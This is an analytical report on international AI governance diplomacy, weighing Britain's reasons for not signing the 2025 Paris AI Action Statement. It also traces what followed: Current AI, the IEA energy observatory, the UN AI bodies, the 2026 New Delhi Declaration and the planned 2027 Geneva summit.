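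National security covers the misuse of civilian AI models by criminals and terrorists as well as national defence. The earlier summits had addressed this misuse even though they were also limited to civil uses, so the footnote limiting the Statement to civil uses does not by itself undermine the national security objection.

Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This supports the view that security was a real priority rather than an excuse for not signing. So does Twycross's letter, which says the government still intended to legislate on AI within "a broader global approach to AI security". But the new name could equally have been meant to please Washington, because it dropped the word "safety", which Vance had pointedly set aside. CSIS noted rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop the word too.

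Downing Street publicly complained that the Statement contained too little. However, an anonymous person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", according to a copy of the article on Unique Tokens. Both complaints could be true of different clauses, but it is difficult to find anything in the Statement that would have restricted Britain.

More importantly, the security explanation does not show why Britain had to refuse. The declaration was not binding and ministers "agreed with much of" it, so Britain could have signed it while publicly asking for more on security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

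### Was Britain defending the Bletchley agenda?

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet took a more generous view of Britain's refusal in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They thought it "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy", because Britain was still funding the institute and other safety research. They hoped that Britain and the EU would work together on managing AI risk.

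A Downing Street spokesman gave this reading some support on 11 February, when he said Britain had always seen the need to build safety into AI "from the outset". But ministers did not criticise France for abandoning the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul, or mention the obvious examples, the unfinished risk thresholds and the International AI Safety Report. If Britain had refused to sign in order to defend that work, ministers would probably have said so, especially since the United States had also refused and its vice president had just told the summit that he was not there to discuss safety.

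Some observers drew the opposite conclusion. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact said that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and trustworthy AI. Full Fact's main concern was AI-generated misinformation, the one risk that the signatories had promised to keep addressing. Safety researchers who cared more about catastrophic risks had less reason to regret that Britain did not sign.

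### Did Britain follow the United States?

Before Britain announced its decision, the Press Association noted reports that it would refuse to sign because of American concerns about the wording. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cites reports that the British government saw little sense in a joint declaration without the United States, the leading AI nation, and did not want to oppose it. Tasioulas and colleagues also suspected "a strategic alignment with the US", combined with a British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

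Britain had a motive to stay on good terms with the United States. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate because it wanted good relations with both Washington and the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it would preserve "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

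Britain's motive for siding with Washington does not prove that it declined to sign for that reason, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which are also close American allies, all signed. Britain backed the sustainability coalition without the American government, even though environmental language was reportedly one of Washington's main complaints. Clark's account of trying to agree a text also suggests that British officials had their own objections, which they were still pursuing when Downing Street called the talks "live".

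The most plausible explanation is that Britain declined to sign because of both these objections and the American decision. British officials seem to have found the text vague and too brief on security, but that alone was a weak reason to break with France and almost every other close partner. Once the United States had decided not to sign, Britain could refuse without being alone, and signing would have meant siding with France in a public disagreement with Washington. No published document shows that this reasoning determined Britain's decision, and every minister who addressed the question denied that it did.

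## What followed, from Paris to New Delhi and after (2025 to December 2026)

All three practical projects in the Paris Statement now exist, as do the two UN bodies that the signatories promised to help start. They differ considerably in size, and some would probably exist without the Statement.

### What became of the Paris projects

The public interest AI platform became Current AI, a non-profit launched on 11 February 2025, the day governments issued the Statement. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) reports an initial investment of $400 million from France and other governments, foundations, and companies such as Google and Salesforce.

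Commitments to Current AI stood at a little over $400 million by around July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. That is hardly more than at the launch, and Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. France had put in €100 million. The Next Web names no other government among the funders, so it is unclear what the platform's eight other founding countries have contributed.

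Current AI did not make its first grants until about sixteen months after the launch. It gave $3.2 million, less than 1% of the pledged total, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages and tools for auditing AI systems.

Besides making grants, the group worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages, and built an open-source chatbot in seven weeks with help from ten organisations. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, defended the small grants by saying that "scale is not always the measure". That defence is reasonable for language datasets, but less so for the group's larger plan to build a complete set of open AI technology, from chips to applications.

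The energy observatory opened sooner, though later than promised. At the Paris summit, Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), promised to open it on 10 April 2025. The agency published a report on energy and AI that month, but the observatory did not open until June, according to a later IEA document. It is a public website with regional data on data centres' electricity use and 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector. Some of the data comes from technology and energy companies, so the agency partly depends on what they choose to share. The IEA expects electricity demand from AI-focused data centres to more than quadruple by 2030.

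The Statement gave the job-market observatories only weak support, but organisers launched a voluntary network at the summit, and the International Labour Organization and the OECD now run it (Kumar, 2026, *AI@Work Labs*). One member is a smaller network of five research labs, in France, Britain, Canada, Brazil and Poland, that study how workers experience AI. Their first annual report mostly reviews other people's research and surveys the labs' own interests, so their joint work has barely begun.

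Britain has taken part in the work on jobs from the start, despite not signing the Statement. At a Paris event on the observatories in February 2025, a British official presented a survey of workers in 13 countries, according to slides from the French Ministry of Labour (2025). The programme for a review meeting a year later, *L'IA & LE MONDE DU TRAVAIL* (2026), lists an official from the same department on a panel with German, Italian and Brazilian colleagues.

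In 2025 the UN General Assembly established the dialogue and scientific panel that the Global Digital Compact had called for, after talks led by Costa Rica and Spain, and several governments welcomed the decision at the Security Council that September, according to a United Nations transcript. Some press reports date the first Global Dialogue to the opening meeting at the General Assembly in September 2025, and others to the first full session in Geneva in July 2026. The Geneva session drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

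The panel was in place by February 2026, when the American news site Common Dreams reported that the panel was calling for a global governance framework with shared standards and monitoring. There is no sign that the Paris Statement changed the timing or design of either body.

Other parts of the Statement, such as the clause on market concentration, have no results to trace.

### The United States opposes global AI governance at the UN

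Seven months after the Paris summit, the American government opposed the kind of UN role that the signatories had supported. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States at the UN Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025 (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). He said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

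Kratsios also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He was therefore rejecting both the concern with extreme danger that had led to the Bletchley summit and the social and environmental themes that France had added.

His remarks lend credibility to press reports that the United States objected to the UN and environmental language, but they cannot prove why it refused to sign in February.

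In 2025, the U.S. government repeated its position to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. It called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". It also said it was ready to work with other countries to foster innovation. American officials thus opposed international bodies with authority over AI, but not all cooperation.

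By this time the administration had an alternative to offer. In July 2025 Trump issued an order on AI exports, which CSIS describes as an attempt to spread American technology, standards and governance models around the world. At the Security Council, Kratsios promised to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure.

Britain took a different position at the same debate. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, warned of new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and accidental escalation between armed forces. He said AI could add the equivalent of "a new Japan" to world electricity consumption, and he welcomed a UN report on military AI as a chance to build new safeguards. He treated the UN as a useful place to work on these risks, but did not propose binding rules.

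### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and opened it to about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Governments nevertheless produced a declaration, and the United States, the United Kingdom and China endorsed it.

The reported number of endorsements ranges from 86 to 91, partly because some reports count only countries and partly because governments kept joining. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, from 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91 on 24 February.

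The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural development. One more country must have joined after the count reached 91.

About 60 countries signed the Paris Statement, so New Delhi's support was clearly wider. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, all but Türkiye endorsed the new text. Russia, Iran and Cuba also endorsed it, which put the United States on a list with several of its adversaries. Djibouti, Nigeria, South Africa and Uruguay had signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, although Nigeria is a founding member of the Paris AI platform. As with the Paris list, a country's absence does not prove that it refused.

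### How the two texts differ

| Subject | Paris Statement (2025) | New Delhi Declaration (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Wants to reduce digital divides and stresses the urgent need to help developing countries | Wants affordable access to AI resources for "all countries"; does not use the word "inclusive" |
| Environment | Calls for "sustainable" AI and welcomes the energy observatory | Calls for energy-efficient AI and notes its demands on natural resources; no mention of climate or sustainability |
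| Market concentration | Wants to avoid it | No mention |
| Human rights and gender equality | Lists both as subjects for global reflection | No mention of either |
| International governance | Supports the UN dialogue and scientific panel | Supports "international cooperation" in general; no mention of the UN |
| Safety | Commends the earlier summits and promises to keep addressing risks to information integrity | Supports secure and trustworthy AI; no mention of the earlier summits or of any specific danger |

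The emphasis on inclusion survived better than the table may suggest. The New Delhi signatories say that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. They also refer to several schemes for spreading AI, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which concerns access to basic AI resources, and a "commons" through which countries can copy each other's successful uses of AI.

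Linguistic diversity, which the Paris signatories had mentioned, moved to a separate commitment. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that governments and organisations promised to develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages.

The environmental language changed more. An efficient system uses less energy per task, but total energy use can still rise if people use AI for many more tasks. The signatories also present efficiency as a way to make AI more affordable and speed up local innovation. A government with no interest in climate policy could support efficiency just to lower costs.

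The New Delhi text is even less specific about safety than the Paris statement, which researchers had criticised. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The signatories say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and they recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also mention one practical project, the Trusted AI Commons, which is a shared collection of testing tools and good practice.

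As in Paris, more detailed safety work took place outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. According to Brookings, it discusses tests for dangerous capabilities and companies' commitments to act if a model has them.

#### What "voluntary" and "sovereignty" add

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages, at least once in each of the seven thematic sections, and "non-binding" appears three times. The signatories also promise to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty" and to support access to AI "while respecting national laws".

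In New Delhi, governments described nearly every charter, platform and set of principles they mentioned as "voluntary". This does not change the declaration's legal force, since the Paris Statement was also non-binding, but it does limit how officials can build on the text. It will be harder for anyone to argue later that governments had accepted them as the beginning of an international regime.

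The declaration's wording is also cautious. The signatories mostly "take note of" the new schemes, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without approving its contents. A government could endorse the declaration without joining any of the schemes.

### Did the text move, or did Washington?

Kratsios led the American delegation in New Delhi and spoke on 20 February, before India released the declaration, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the official text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he repeats that the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He complains that the UN's Global Dialogue maintains "a general atmosphere of fear" and says that "obsessions" such as climate and equity become excuses for bureaucracy and central control.

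He also warned governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He did not mention the declaration. The United States did endorse it, although Common Dreams had reasonably concluded that the country would "apparently" not.

Kratsios spent much of the speech selling American AI. He argued that no country could realistically build every part of its own AI industry, and that governments could keep control of their data and policies while using American chips and models. He announced new financing for developing countries that buy American AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer programme, to help them use it.

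One reading of the endorsement is that the wording moved closer to Washington's position. Kratsios's comments on global governance were almost identical in September 2025 and February 2026, while the text changed a great deal. The new text omits nearly all the language that American officials reportedly disliked in Paris: "inclusive", "sustainable", diversity and the UN. Its phrase about national sovereignty also resembles what the United States had told the First Committee.

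It is much harder to show that the United States caused these changes. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text and already contains the language on sovereignty and voluntary measures. Kratsios's speech ten days later therefore could not have prompted that language. Officials had labelled the draft "revised", so American negotiators may have influenced an earlier version, but the draft does not show who requested which changes.

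Other governments had reasons to want the same wording. At the Security Council, Algeria's foreign minister had named sovereignty as one of three concerns the Global Dialogue must address. Brookings reports that "AI sovereignty" was a major theme in New Delhi, with India as a frequent example.

India also wanted a long list of endorsers. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 20 February that officials were "just trying to maximize the number" and hoped to pass 80. That gave India good reason to remove any clause that might deter any government from signing. Several governments on the final list might have resisted language on human rights or gender equality, so its absence was not necessarily due to American pressure.

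Brookings suggests another reading, that the endorsement "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation". This reading has some support, since an administration that had just criticised symbolic international efforts joined China, Russia and Iran in endorsing one. But the Paris Statement was just as non-binding, so legal status cannot explain why the administration refused one text and accepted the other.

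Circumstances had also changed, because the administration had been new in Paris but a year later had its own AI strategy and an export programme that fitted well with India's call for affordable access to AI. On balance, the text changed much more than American policy did. The American government showed it would join a large declaration that promoted the spread of AI and did not support UN governance, but it did not soften its position on the UN.

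The British endorsement is harder to explain. Ministers had faulted the Paris Statement on global governance and national security, but the New Delhi text has even less on governance, and its general remarks about secure AI do not cover national security. If those gaps were enough to keep Britain from signing in Paris, they should also have kept it from endorsing the New Delhi text.

Britain may have objected to clauses in the Paris statement that India left out, although ministers never named any. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi text, which may have mattered because Britain did not have to choose between Washington and its other partners. Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text does not prove that it followed the United States in 2025, but it weakens the reasons ministers gave for not signing in Paris.

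### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates on 6 July 2026 at the UN's Global Dialogue, the forum that Kratsios had criticised in New Delhi.

Rösti was also speaking for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He said that AI must be firmly anchored in human rights, and warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also asked that groups outside government have a real part in decisions (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

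In August the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at nearly six million Swiss francs. The summit's priorities are to use AI for innovation and social progress, and to make its development and use reliable and responsible.

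The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, discussed the plans with Narendra Modi in New Delhi in October. He called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to the benefits of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

Swiss officials have not said in these outlines whether they will seek another joint declaration. If they do, they will have to decide whether to include the human rights language that Rösti used in July. The Paris statement included such language, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. Both countries later supported India's text, which left that language out.
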